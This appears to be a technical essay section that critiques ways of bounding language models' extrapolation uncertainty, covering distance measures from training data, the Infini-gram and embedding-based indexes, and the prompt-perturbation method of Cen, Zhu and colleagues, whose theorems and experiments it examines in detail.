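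How large might λ be for a real transformer? Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved a limit for a single transformer with fixed weights. If it has D layers and the prefix has n tokens, substituting any one token except the last changes the output scores by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{D-1}}{n},$$

where C depends on the transformer. The reason is that attention averages over the tokens in the prefix, and with fixed weights no single token can have more than a share of order 1/n in that average. Each further layer adds a factor of ln n. The softmax turns a change in the scores into a total variation distance of at most half its size.

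For a two-layer transformer with C = 100, this limits λ to about 0.35 for a prefix of 1,000 tokens and to about 0.006 for one of 100,000. For a transformer with 32 layers, the fraction stays above 1 until the prefix has about $10^{68}$ tokens, so the limit is useless unless C is tiny. Qiao and colleagues also constructed transformers that come within a constant factor of the limit, so no limit that holds for all transformers can be much tighter. A particular trained model may be far less sensitive than the limit allows.

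This result has two further limitations when applied to extrapolation uncertainty. It excludes the last token, which is what separates "ac" from "aa" in the example. Also, C depends on the weights, so the result gives a λ for one model, but the bound needs a λ that holds for the whole class. If the class contains every transformer of a given size, with weights of any magnitude, no λ below 1 holds for all of them, because larger output weights can turn any small difference in the scores into near certainty about different tokens. A useful bound needs a limit on the weights or on the sensitivity itself.

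### Agreement and correctness

Extrapolation uncertainty also limits a model's error if the true next-token distribution p belongs to the class and the trained model q matches p after every training prefix. In that case, p and q are one of the pairs in the definition, so the distance between them is at most $\mathcal U_{\mathcal P}(\delta)$ after any prefix within δ of the training data.

Without the first condition, the uncertainty doesn't indicate how large the error is. A class with only one model has an uncertainty of 0 because there are no other predictions to compare, but that model can be wrong everywhere. The three-token class is a less trivial example. If the next token in real text depends on both tokens of the prefix, the right prediction after "ba" may differ completely from the one after "aa". All the models that fit the training data would still make the same wrong prediction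 after "ba".

Shen and Meinshausen worked out what happens to engression when its main assumption fails in this way. In their setting, the training inputs take only two values and the true function is quadratic with post-additive noise, but engression assumes pre-additive noise. Suppose the function is $x+x^2$ and the two inputs are 2 and 3. As the sample grows, engression converges to the line $6x-6$, which matches the function at both inputs but gives 54 instead of 110 at $x=10$. Pre-additive noise would make the responses vary more where the function is steeper. Here they vary equally at both inputs, so engression fits a constant slope.

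Shen and Meinshausen consider the line a useful fallback, since many quadratics pass through two points and all have the same least-squares error. That seems fair, but the line is unique only under an assumption that is false here.

If two models' predictions after some prefix are a distance of 0.8 apart, at least one must be 0.4 or more from the truth. But models that agree can both be far from the truth. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to estimate how uncertain their answers are, and warns that the estimate can be too low if the models have similar training data or architectures.

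Extrapolation uncertainty describes a class of models, so a high value does not necessarily apply to a particular model. It depends on the worst pair of models in the class and the worst prefix within δ, and training may never produce those models. It also does not distinguish between prompts with the same δ, such as "ba" and "ac", which have nothing else in common. Dropping the outer supremum and recording the largest disagreement for each prefix, as in the table above, would distinguish these two prompts, but the results would still describe the class.

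### When the fit is only approximate

The definition compares only models that agree exactly on the training support, and no two separately trained language models do. A natural relaxation is to allow a tolerance ε, so that q and r may differ by up to ε in total variation distance after each training prefix. In the bound for slowly changing models, the middle term is then ε instead of 0:

$$\mathcal U_{\mathcal P}^{\varepsilon}(\delta)\le\min(1,\,\varepsilon+2\lambda\delta).$$

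With ε = 0.02, the earlier bound of 0.3 rises only to 0.32. The increase can be much larger for other classes. Polynomials of degree ten have an uncertainty of 0 if the training inputs fill the interval from −1 to 1, because any eleven points determine such a polynomial. But two such polynomials that differ by at most 0.001 on the whole interval can differ by 262 at x = 2.

The same thing can happen with language models. For example, a class might contain just two models, whose predictions differ by 0.01 after one training prefix and by 1 after an unseen prefix next to it. The original definition doesn't compare them because they don't agree exactly on the training support, so the uncertainty is 0. A tolerance of 0.01 allows the comparison, and the uncertainty becomes 1. In practice, an uncertainty of 0 is therefore reassuring only if it stays low when models are allowed to differ slightly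 on the training support.

A realistic ε depends on the amount of data. For quadratic curves with pre-additive noise, Shen and Meinshausen proved an upper bound on the error in engression's estimated coefficients. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data halves it. Their bound on the error of a predicted quantile grows with the square of x, so predictions far outside the data need a much larger sample to guarantee the same accuracy.

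This problem is harder for language models. Most long prefixes in a corpus occur only once, so the corpus shows just one next token for each, which is very little information about the whole next-token distribution. Even for prefixes in its training data, a model therefore has to infer most of the distribution from similar prefixes. A low average loss doesn't guarantee a small ε, because the bound above needs a good fit at the training prefix nearest to the prompt, and that prefix may be too rare to affect the average much.

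## How far is a sequence from the training data?

The choice of distance determines which prefixes count as close to the training data. Cen and colleagues want a semantic distance, but their example, the Hamming distance, only counts the tokens that differ, so two sentences with opposite meanings can be close.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a simple negation. Human raters scored the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.96 out of 1. In the table below, the original headline is the only training text, each word is one token, and the negation is "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity". The last row gives Cao's results for nine embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding.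 A cosine similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Compared with the original | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | 4 | 4 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 3 |
| Longest run of words in common | 4 | 2 |
| Two-word sequences not in the original | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.93–0.97 | 0.82–0.95 |

Most people would call the paraphrase closer to the original. The paraphrase and the negation are equally far from it by Hamming distance, but the negation is closer by the next three measures and in eight of the nine embedding models. The ninth model gives a tie.

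### Counting edits

Inserting "not" shifts every later word by one place, so the Hamming distance is 4, counting the padding at the end of the shorter headline. Similarly, one extra token at the start of a long prompt can change almost every position.

Edit distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence, $s$, into another, $s'$. Write $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ tokens of $s$ and the first $j$ tokens of $s'$. Then

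$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[s_i\neq s'_j]\,\},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. To find the closest stretch of a corpus, a computer fills in a similar table with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each token of the corpus. For a 1,000-token prompt and DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens, the table has $3.3\times10^{16}$ cells. At a billion cells per second, one prompt would take about a year.

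A lower limit on the edit distance is much easier to compute. If a text is $k$ edits from a training sequence, the edits cut it into at most $k+1$ stretches that each occur word for word in the training data. If a 1,000-token text were ten edits away, these stretches would average at least 90 tokens, and the longest match ending at each position would average at least 45. Merrill and colleagues measured an average of 4.74 for recent human-written texts. By the same arithmetic, 1,000-token texts of this kind are on average at least 95 edits from anything in the Pile. At that distance, the bound $\min(1,2\lambda\delta)$ for slowly changing models is useless unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.005.

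Negation makes the bound useless at short distances too. Suppose inserting "not" can change the next-token distribution by 0.6 in total variation distance, as it probably should in some contexts. If δ counts edits, then λ is at least 0.6 and the bound reaches 1 after one edit.

### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

Exact matching is far cheaper because a computer can sort the corpus in advance. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

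1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part it searches, which takes about 41 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. The phrase "the cat slept" is not in the list, but would fall between entries 5 and 6. The longest opening it shares with any entry is "the cat", and at least one of these two entries must start with it.

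Such an index can measure both the longest match at the end of a prefix and the share of its $n$-token sequences that are new:

$$\ell(s)=\max\{k:\text{the last }k\text{ tokens of }s\text{ occur in the corpus}\},$$

$$\nu_n(s)=\frac{\text{number of }n\text{-token sequences in }s\text{ that the corpus lacks}}{|s|-n+1}.$$

In the polar bear example, $\ell$ is 3 for the negation ("help fight obesity") and 1 for the paraphrase ("obesity").

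Liu and colleagues built their Infini-gram index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine, and it takes 7 bytes per token. At 7 bytes per token, an index of DeepSeek's corpus would take about 230 terabytes, or somewhat more because of its larger vocabulary. Merrill and colleagues used a structure that takes 29 bytes per token, but its search time does not grow with the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index of raw bytes, intended for petabyte-scale corpora.

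In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) extended Infini-gram to search the full training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI makes public. The system compares a model's response with 4.6 trillion tokens and shows the documents that contain long, distinctive matches. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average on a machine without graphics processors. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the response.

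However, small changes to a text can break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name cut the match short, and OLMoTrace was far worse than a competing method at finding the source.

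As a model generates text, its output becomes part of the prefix, so the novelty of that output matters too. Merrill and colleagues generated 500 texts without a prompt using Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile. The Pile lacked 93% of the ten-token sequences in these texts, compared with 98% for new human text. When the model always chose the most probable token, the share fell to 69%. The average stretch of text matching the Pile grew from 4.18 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.19 for the largest. Model text therefore stays closer to the training data than human text does, but a model soon produces prefixes that the data lacks.

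### Models with undisclosed data

Outsiders can't index training data that a model's developer keeps secret. They can search a public web corpus instead, but the developer may have filtered out text that the corpus contains or bought text that it lacks.

Another option is to test whether the model can complete a long passage word for word, though success doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences.

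Some of these sequences had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, while others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Deleting partial matches as well reduced the share to about 1%. A successful completion is therefore good evidence that the training data contained similar text or that the sequence is easy to predict, but not that the data contained the exact sequence.

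### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings can match texts that have few words in common. With an embedding function $e$, the distance to the nearest training sequence is

$$d(s',\mathcal S)=\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\left(1-\frac{e(s')\cdot e(s)}{\|e(s')\|\,\|e(s)\|}\right).$$

Most of the computation goes into running a neural network over the whole corpus. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) embedded 260 gigabytes of training data for the open model Olmo 3, including 1% of its pretraining data, in about two days on eight H100 processors. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be roughly 500 times as much text and would take the same processors almost three years. A large AI company could embed that much text in days, but few outside groups could.

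Spiesberger and colleagues searched for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark questions, training texts that pose the same task in different words or supply the key idea for solving it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one. Standard filters, most of which look for exact or nearly exact matches, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs the researchers found. Among the closest 0.1% of training texts, 60–85% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, while almost none of those with the lowest similarities were. Embedding search can therefore find related text that exact matching misses.

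Cosine similarity is less reliable for negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a copy with "very well" added. Negating one of the two raises the similarity to 0.98. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a filter meant to detect rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. The filter missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

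But the polar bear headline is atypical. For sentence pairs that human raters scored above 0.8, Cao's embedding models placed a sentence closer to its partner than to its negation 77% of the time on average. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that changed about the same number of words. The two best embedding models rated a random paraphrase as more similar than a random reversal 79–90% of the time, although with only ten pairs of each kind per task. Embeddings seem to contain information about negation, but differences in wording often outweigh it.

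Mahalanobis distance is a cheaper way to use embeddings. It replaces the training texts with their mean embedding $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Suppose the embeddings have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate scores $2^2/2^2=1$, while a point 2 units from the mean along the second scores $2^2/0.5^2=16$. After one pass over the training data, the computation needed to score a new prompt does not depend on the size of the corpus.

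This method treats the training data as a single cluster. If half of the embeddings lie near −3 and the other half near 3, their mean is 0, so a prompt at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no training text is near it. A corpus that mixes poems, tax law and Python code could easily have such gaps.

### Why perplexity is a poor measure of distance

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, needs no access to the training data and is cheap to compute, since one pass through the model is enough. The trouble is that a text can have high perplexity either because the model doesn't know this kind of text or because nobody could predict it. If $p$ is the process that produces the text, the expected loss per token is

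$$H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ is the loss of a perfect model and the KL divergence is the extra loss due to the model's errors. For random digits, a perfect model has a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats and a perplexity of 10, however many such digits it has seen. A model that is wrong by 2 nats on text with an entropy of 0.3 nats has the same perplexity. In contrast, a run of consecutive large numbers may be absent from the training data and still have a perplexity near 1. Perplexity also relies on the very predictions that are in question.

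Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, observed such failures in a model trained to summarise BBC articles. They measured how well various scores separated BBC articles from other texts using the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar text scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The perplexity of the model's summaries had an AUROC of 0.42 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, so by this score those articles looked more familiar than BBC articles more often than not. For Reddit stories, the AUROC was 0.91.

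Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the training data minus the distance to a broad sample of web text. When computed from the embeddings of the summaries, it detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.96, and the Reddit stories with an AUROC above 0.99.

### Does distance predict error?

Recognising an unfamiliar text is useful only if the model does worse on it. Ren and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the summaries and compared the ratings with each score. The table gives the Kendall correlations, which are 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. Signs are chosen so that a positive value means the score predicted quality.

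| Score | BBC articles only | Four datasets together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity with input and output distances | 0.235 | 0.422 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the better single score across datasets, but it was nearly useless among the BBC articles. It seems to have helped mostly by separating summaries by the kind of text they came from. Combining it with perplexity worked best on the mixed texts.

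Later experiments with larger models were less encouraging. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) tested uncertainty scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, using each score to reject the least trustworthy answers first. On most datasets, Mahalanobis distance computed from one embedding of the whole sequence did about as well as rejecting answers at random.

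Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by averaging the distances of the individual tokens. Because pretraining data is rarely public, they measured distance from the model's own good answers to similar questions, rather than from the training data. Using only good answers helped a lot, which suggests that the distance partly measures how much an answer resembles a good one. A regression that combined these distances with the model's probability for its answer did well on familiar tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the regression scored 0.353, but only 0.122 when its training examples came only from other datasets. The model's probability alone scored 0.277.

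*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from a question occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. For general knowledge questions, these counts predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.6. When the answer was in a passage supplied with the question, the counts did not predict correctness at all. The probability the model assigned to its answer was always a better predictor. This is a fairly weak test of distance, though, because a question made of common phrases can still be about an obscure fact.

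Longer matches are more informative about the next token. Merrill and colleagues examined positions in new text where the preceding $n-1$ tokens occurred in the Pile. For $n$ above 10, Pythia-12B's loss on the next token was about half as large when the Pile also contained those tokens followed by that next token as when it did not. Part of this difference may arise because predictable continuations, which are easier for the model anyway, are also more likely to be in the Pile. Infini-gram's counting rule predicted 47% of tokens in human-written text correctly, but more than 75% when at least the last 15 tokens of the prefix matched the corpus.

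These are all correlations. Spiesberger and colleagues instead changed the training data, by training Olmo 3 further on versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Training on exact copies or reworded versions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, both on those questions and on the other half. Training on the corpus texts with the most similar embeddings barely changed accuracy. But these texts had a cosine similarity to the questions of at most about 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show how training on much more similar texts would affect accuracy.

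### One prompt or a whole corpus

The distance of a prompt from the training data differs from the divergence between two corpora. Suppose a training corpus consists of two prompts, in proportions of 90% and 10%, and users send the same two prompts in the opposite proportions. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.8, but every prompt a user sends is at distance 0 from the training data. Conversely, new articles from a newspaper can follow the same distribution as the old ones, even though nearly every long prefix in them did not appear in the old ones.

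Measures of whole datasets can still help predict average performance. Ren and colleagues also tested a translation model on several kinds of text. None of their scores separated legal documents from text in the training domain, and these documents shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so accepting them as familiar was reasonable.

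Bounds based on the divergence between distributions limit the average error on a new corpus, but not the error on a single rare prompt.

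## Can perturbing the prompt bound the uncertainty?

If one substitution can change a model's prediction by at most λ, extrapolation uncertainty is at most $2\lambda\delta$, but ordinary transformers don't guarantee a useful λ. Cen, Zhu and colleagues therefore enforce a small λ by randomly altering the prompt before each prediction. Two similar prompts often become the same altered prompt, so the model's predictions for them can't differ much.

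### Predicting from an altered prompt

The method combines an ordinary language model, called the base model, with a perturber that alters the prefix. To produce a token, a computer first draws an altered prefix from the perturber, then draws the token from the base model's prediction after that altered prefix. Write $T(\tilde s\mid s)$ for the probability that the perturber turns $s$ into $\tilde s$, and $p$ for the base model. The perturbed model $q$ then averages the base model's predictions:

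$$q(x\mid s)=\sum_{\tilde s}T(\tilde s\mid s)\,p(x\mid\tilde s).$$

Suppose the perturber leaves "Vänern is the largest lake in" unchanged 60% of the time, changes "largest" to "biggest" 30% of the time and drops the word 10% of the time. If the base model gives "Sweden" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 after these three versions, the perturbed model gives it a probability of $0.54+0.24+0.04=0.82$.

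Training also uses altered prefixes. The objective is the base model's log-probability for the true next token after an altered prefix, averaged over alterations. In their experiments on real text, Cen, Zhu and colleagues add just one altered copy of the corpus to the original and train on both.

This objective is convenient, but it isn't the likelihood of the perturbed model, which would take the average before the logarithm. Suppose x always follows prefix A, y always follows an equally common prefix B, and the perturber swaps A and B 20% of the time. During training, x follows A in 80% of the base model's examples, so the base model learns a probability of 0.8. In use, the perturber swaps the prefixes again, and the perturbed model gives x after A a probability of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, even with unlimited data. Long prefixes rarely turn into one another, so the effect is probably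 small. But a low extrapolation uncertainty limits a model's error only if the model predicts correctly on the training prefixes, and this objective doesn't optimize exactly that.

### A bound from random replacement

Theorem 3 of Cen, Zhu and colleagues limits the uncertainty of the perturbed class without any assumption about the base models. For any set of tokens $E$,

$$q(E\mid s)-q(E\mid s')=\sum_{\tilde s}\big[T(\tilde s\mid s)-T(\tilde s\mid s')\big]\,p(E\mid\tilde s)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(T(\cdot\mid s),T(\cdot\mid s')\big),$$

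because $p(E\mid\tilde s)$ always lies between 0 and 1. The predictions after two prefixes can't be further apart than the distributions of their altered versions. By the same triangle inequality as for slowly changing models, two perturbed models that agree after $s$ differ after $s'$ by at most twice that distance.

Their Proposition 2 works this out for a perturber that replaces each token independently, with probability β, by a random draw from a fixed distribution. Suppose $s$ and $s'$ differ in $k$ tokens. Toss the same coins for both prefixes and draw the same replacements. The two altered versions can differ only if at least one of the $k$ differing tokens survives, which has probability $1-\beta^k\le k(1-\beta)$. One substitution therefore changes the prediction by at most $\lambda=1-\beta$, and

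$$\mathcal U(\delta)\le\min\big(1,\;2(1-\beta)\,\delta\big).$$

| Replacement probability β | Tokens left intact | Bound at δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 97.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires $(1-\beta)\delta$, the average number of differing tokens the perturber leaves in place, to be less than one half. That means β must be above 0.5 at distance 1 and above 0.95 at distance 10. (Using $1-\beta^k$ directly lowers the second threshold to about 0.933.) By the arithmetic in the last section, new texts of 1,000 tokens are on average at least 95 edits from anything in the Pile. At that distance, the perturber would have to replace more than 99.4% of the tokens, leaving about five of the original 1,000.

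The experiments on real text perturb 2.5% of the tokens. If we treat this fraction as β, the bound at distance 1 is $2\times0.975=1.95$. Cen, Zhu and colleagues also tried intensities of up to 40% and found that moderate ones worked best. Even 40% gives a bound of 1.2, so none of the real-text experiments reaches the range where the bound is informative. The proposition also doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because they insert random tokens, and each insertion shifts every later token.

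A better proof couldn't tighten the bound much, because some models reach it. In the following example, prefixes are one token long, the only training prefix is "a", and the perturber replaces any token with "c" 80% of the time. The table gives the probability that the next token is x rather than y, the only other possibility.

| Prefix | Base model 1 | Base model 2 | Perturbed model 1 | Perturbed model 2 |
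|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (training) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b (unseen) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| c (unseen) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The two perturbed models agree after "a". After "b" they are 0.4 apart, which is exactly $2(1-0.8)$.

### What the bound costs

A perturber strong enough to give a useful bound also blurs distinctions that the model needs. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" differ in one word, which may be one token. A good model's predictions after them are almost as far apart as possible, but a perturbed model's can be at most $1-\beta$ apart. Suppose the model gives "Paris" probability $r$ after the first prompt and "Madrid" the same probability after the second. It then gives "Paris" at most $1-r$ after the second, so the predictions are at least $2r-1$ apart. Hence

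$$r\le 1-\tfrac{\beta}{2}.$$

With β = 0.5, where the bound at distance 1 starts to become informative, neither answer can exceed 0.75 if both are equally likely. With β = 0.9, which gives a bound of 0.2, the limit is 0.55. These limits hold even if the training data contain both sentences a million times. The true next-token distribution then lies outside the perturbed class, so a low uncertainty doesn't measure how wrong the models are.

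A more selective perturber can partly avoid this problem. Suppose it changes only the words "largest" and "biggest", and 80% of the time it replaces either word with a random choice between the two. A prompt with "largest" then keeps that word with probability 0.6, and a prompt with "biggest" ends up with "largest" with probability 0.4. The distributions of altered versions are 0.2 apart, so the bound for an unseen prompt that differs from a training prompt only in this word is 0.4. Because the perturber never changes "France" to "Spain", the model can still distinguish them, but the bound for an unseen question about Spain is 1. The guarantee covers only the differences that the perturber's designer chose to ignore.

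### When the uncertainty is exactly zero

Theorem 4 covers the extreme case, where every unseen prefix has exactly the same distribution of altered versions as some training prefix (Assumption 2). Each perturbed model must then make the same prediction after both prefixes. Perturbed models that agree on the training support therefore agree everywhere, so the class is extrapolable.

Cen, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the assumption by dividing all token sequences into domains. The perturber replaces a prefix with a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the prefix's domain, and the training data contain at least one prefix from each domain. If questions about capitals formed one domain, the model would have to give the same distribution of answers for France, Spain and Japan.

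A perturber that erases the whole prompt also satisfies the assumption, because every prefix becomes the same empty one. The best model of this kind predicts each token with probability equal to its average frequency in the corpus. Its extrapolation uncertainty is 0, but it is useless because it ignores what the user asks.

It is hard to accept that Assumption 2 is mild, as Cen, Zhu and colleagues call it. A useful perturber would have to merge prompts that have the same correct continuation and keep all others apart, including a sentence and its negation. Building such a perturber for every unseen prompt would require solving most of the problem first. Random replacement doesn't satisfy the assumption for any β below 1, because the distributions of altered versions of two prefixes that differ in even one token are at least $1-\beta$ apart.

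### Does perturbation shrink the uncertainty of the base class?

Theorems 1 and 2 compare the perturbed class with the base class. Both rely on Assumption 1, that if two perturbed models agree after every training prefix, so do their base models. Theorem 1 states that if the base class is extrapolable, so is the perturbed class. If two perturbed models agree on the training support, their base models also agree there by Assumption 1. Because the base class is extrapolable, the base models then agree everywhere, and so do their averages, the perturbed models.

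Theorem 2 concerns global uncertainty, the largest disagreement over all possible prefixes. Let $\alpha(T)$ be the largest total variation distance between the altered versions of any two prefixes. Then

$$\mathcal U^{(\infty)}_{\text{perturbed}}\le 2\,\alpha(T)\;\mathcal U^{(\infty)}_{\text{base}},$$

so perturbation is certain to reduce a positive global uncertainty whenever $\alpha(T)$ is below one half. Together, Theorems 1 and 4 give what Cen, Zhu and colleagues call double robustness: the perturbed class is extrapolable if either the base class (under Assumption 1) or the perturber is good enough.

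Proposition 2 states that $\alpha(T)\le\ell(1-\beta)$ when the perturber can replace only the last $\ell$ tokens, but this is false for prefixes longer than $\ell$ tokens. With $\ell=4$ and $\beta=0.9$, the bound would be 0.4, and the global uncertainty would fall by at least a fifth. But two 20-token prefixes that differ in their first token keep that difference through every alteration, so their altered versions never coincide and $\alpha(T)$ is 1. The proof assumes that two prefixes can differ in at most $\ell$ places. For the same reason, the bound $2(1-\beta)\delta$ holds only if the differing tokens are among those the perturber can replace.

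If the perturber can replace all $L$ tokens of a prefix, the inequality becomes $\alpha(T)\le L(1-\beta)$. This bound is below one half only if, on average, less than half a token of the whole prompt is left unreplaced. For a 20-token prompt, β must exceed 0.975, so the perturber would have to replace more than 97.5% of the tokens on average, whereas the experiments replace 2.5%.

Assumption 1 is also stronger than it looks. In the example with "a", "b" and "c", the two perturbed models make the same prediction after the only training prefix, but their base models make opposite predictions there. According to Proposition 2, Assumption 1 holds for random replacement if the replacement tokens come from outside the training support. The example meets that condition, so the proposition is false unless something else restricts the base class. Without such a restriction, Assumption 1 fails whenever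 the perturber can turn a training prefix into an unseen one, as it is meant to.

Assumption 1 can hold if the base class is restricted. Cen, Zhu and colleagues prove that it holds for models in which the probability of each token is a linear function of a fixed list of features of the prefix, provided that the averaged features of the altered training prefixes vary in every direction. Language models pass such linear scores through a softmax, so this result doesn't cover them. Without Assumption 1, the bound has an extra term called the perturbation cost. Theorem 3 doesn't require the assumption or include the extra term.

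### Synthetic sequences

Cen, Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it. They drew 500 training sequences of at most ten tokens, with vocabularies of 50 to 800 tokens, and compared the model's transition probabilities with the true ones. For the larger vocabularies, perturbation clearly reduced the average error on unseen cases, and stronger perturbation reduced it more.

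Cen, Zhu and colleagues describe the unseen test cases as pairs whose first token is absent from the training data, but their caption refers to unobserved pairs. Each sequence starts with a uniformly random token, so 500 sequences would almost always cover a vocabulary of 50, leaving nothing to test under the first description. Even with a vocabulary of 800, only about three tokens would never come first in a pair if all the sequences had full length. If the caption is right, most test cases pair a first token seen in training with a second token that, by chance, never follows it there. In this language the prefix is effectively just the previous token, so errors in these cases come from the finite sample, not from extrapolation.

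The perturber may also have had an unfair advantage. To imitate synonyms, it replaced a token only with tokens that are likely both after the preceding token and before the following one. It probably used the true transition probabilities to select these replacements. If so, the altered sequences gave the model information about the probabilities in the test.

### Generated text

For real text, Cen, Zhu and colleagues trained three small models, released between 2019 and 2022, on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2. The models then received the first 20 tokens of texts from WebText, a collection of web pages, and wrote 80 more. The Mauve score measures how closely a collection of these continuations resembles the human originals, and is close to 1 if they look alike. One rival method, EMO, penalises a wrong token less if it is similar to the right one (Ren, Wu and Zhu, *EMO*, 2023). The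 table gives the Mauve scores on WebText.

| Model | Ordinary training | EMO | Perturbed training | Perturbed EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Perturbation improved on ordinary training for all three models, but EMO did slightly better for GPT-2. The gain of 0.04 for GPT-Neo is smaller than 0.048, the largest standard error that Cen, Zhu and colleagues report. On the test texts of WikiText-2 itself, GPT-2's score rose from 0.74 to 0.89, a larger gain than on WebText, so the effect of perturbation isn't specific to unfamiliar text.

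A separate comparison of perturbation intensities gives different scores for what appears to be the same setting. On WebText, GPT-2 scored 0.695 with 2.5% insertion and 0.507 without perturbation, compared with 0.57 and 0.47 in the table. The difference between 0.695 and 0.57 is larger than the gain of 0.10 in the main result. The scores in the separate comparison are closer to those of models trained with another objective, the Brier score (0.67 with perturbation and 0.49 without), so the two sets of runs may have used different training objectives. Replacement, deletion and insertion all gave similar results. Cen, Zhu and colleagues also chose the 2.5% intensity based on WebText scores, then used WebText to compare their method with others.

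The bigger problem is that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText, so it was hardly unfamiliar data. This matters only if the experiments started from OpenAI's weights, and they almost certainly did. Cen, Zhu and colleagues follow the set-up of Ren, Wu and Zhu, who fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 and OPT-125M models, and they use the same learning rate, batch size and input length. In one of their sample texts, the ordinary GPT-2 model also continues the start of a news story about Hillary Clinton's campaign with Sanders, the Iowa caucuses and Goldman Sachs. A model trained only on WikiText-2's small set of Wikipedia articles would be very unlikely to produce that.

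The test texts come from a part of WebText that OpenAI had set aside, so the exact prefixes may still have been new to GPT-2. But the training support includes all the text that shaped the weights, and WikiText-2 is a tiny part of that. The experiment may mostly measure how much of GPT-2's earlier ability remains after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. In the published samples, four of the five unperturbed methods reproduce WikiText's formatting marks, such as "@-@" for a hyphen, while the perturbed model's sample has none. Some of the gain in Mauve may come from this formatting difference.

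Cen, Zhu and colleagues also tried perturbing GPT-2's prefixes only in training or only in use. Neither was clearly better than ordinary training on WebText, but doing both was. Theorem 3 doesn't easily explain this difference, because it covers every base model, however it was trained. The model perturbed only in use therefore belongs to the perturbed class and has the same guarantee, but it did not perform significantly better than the ordinary model.

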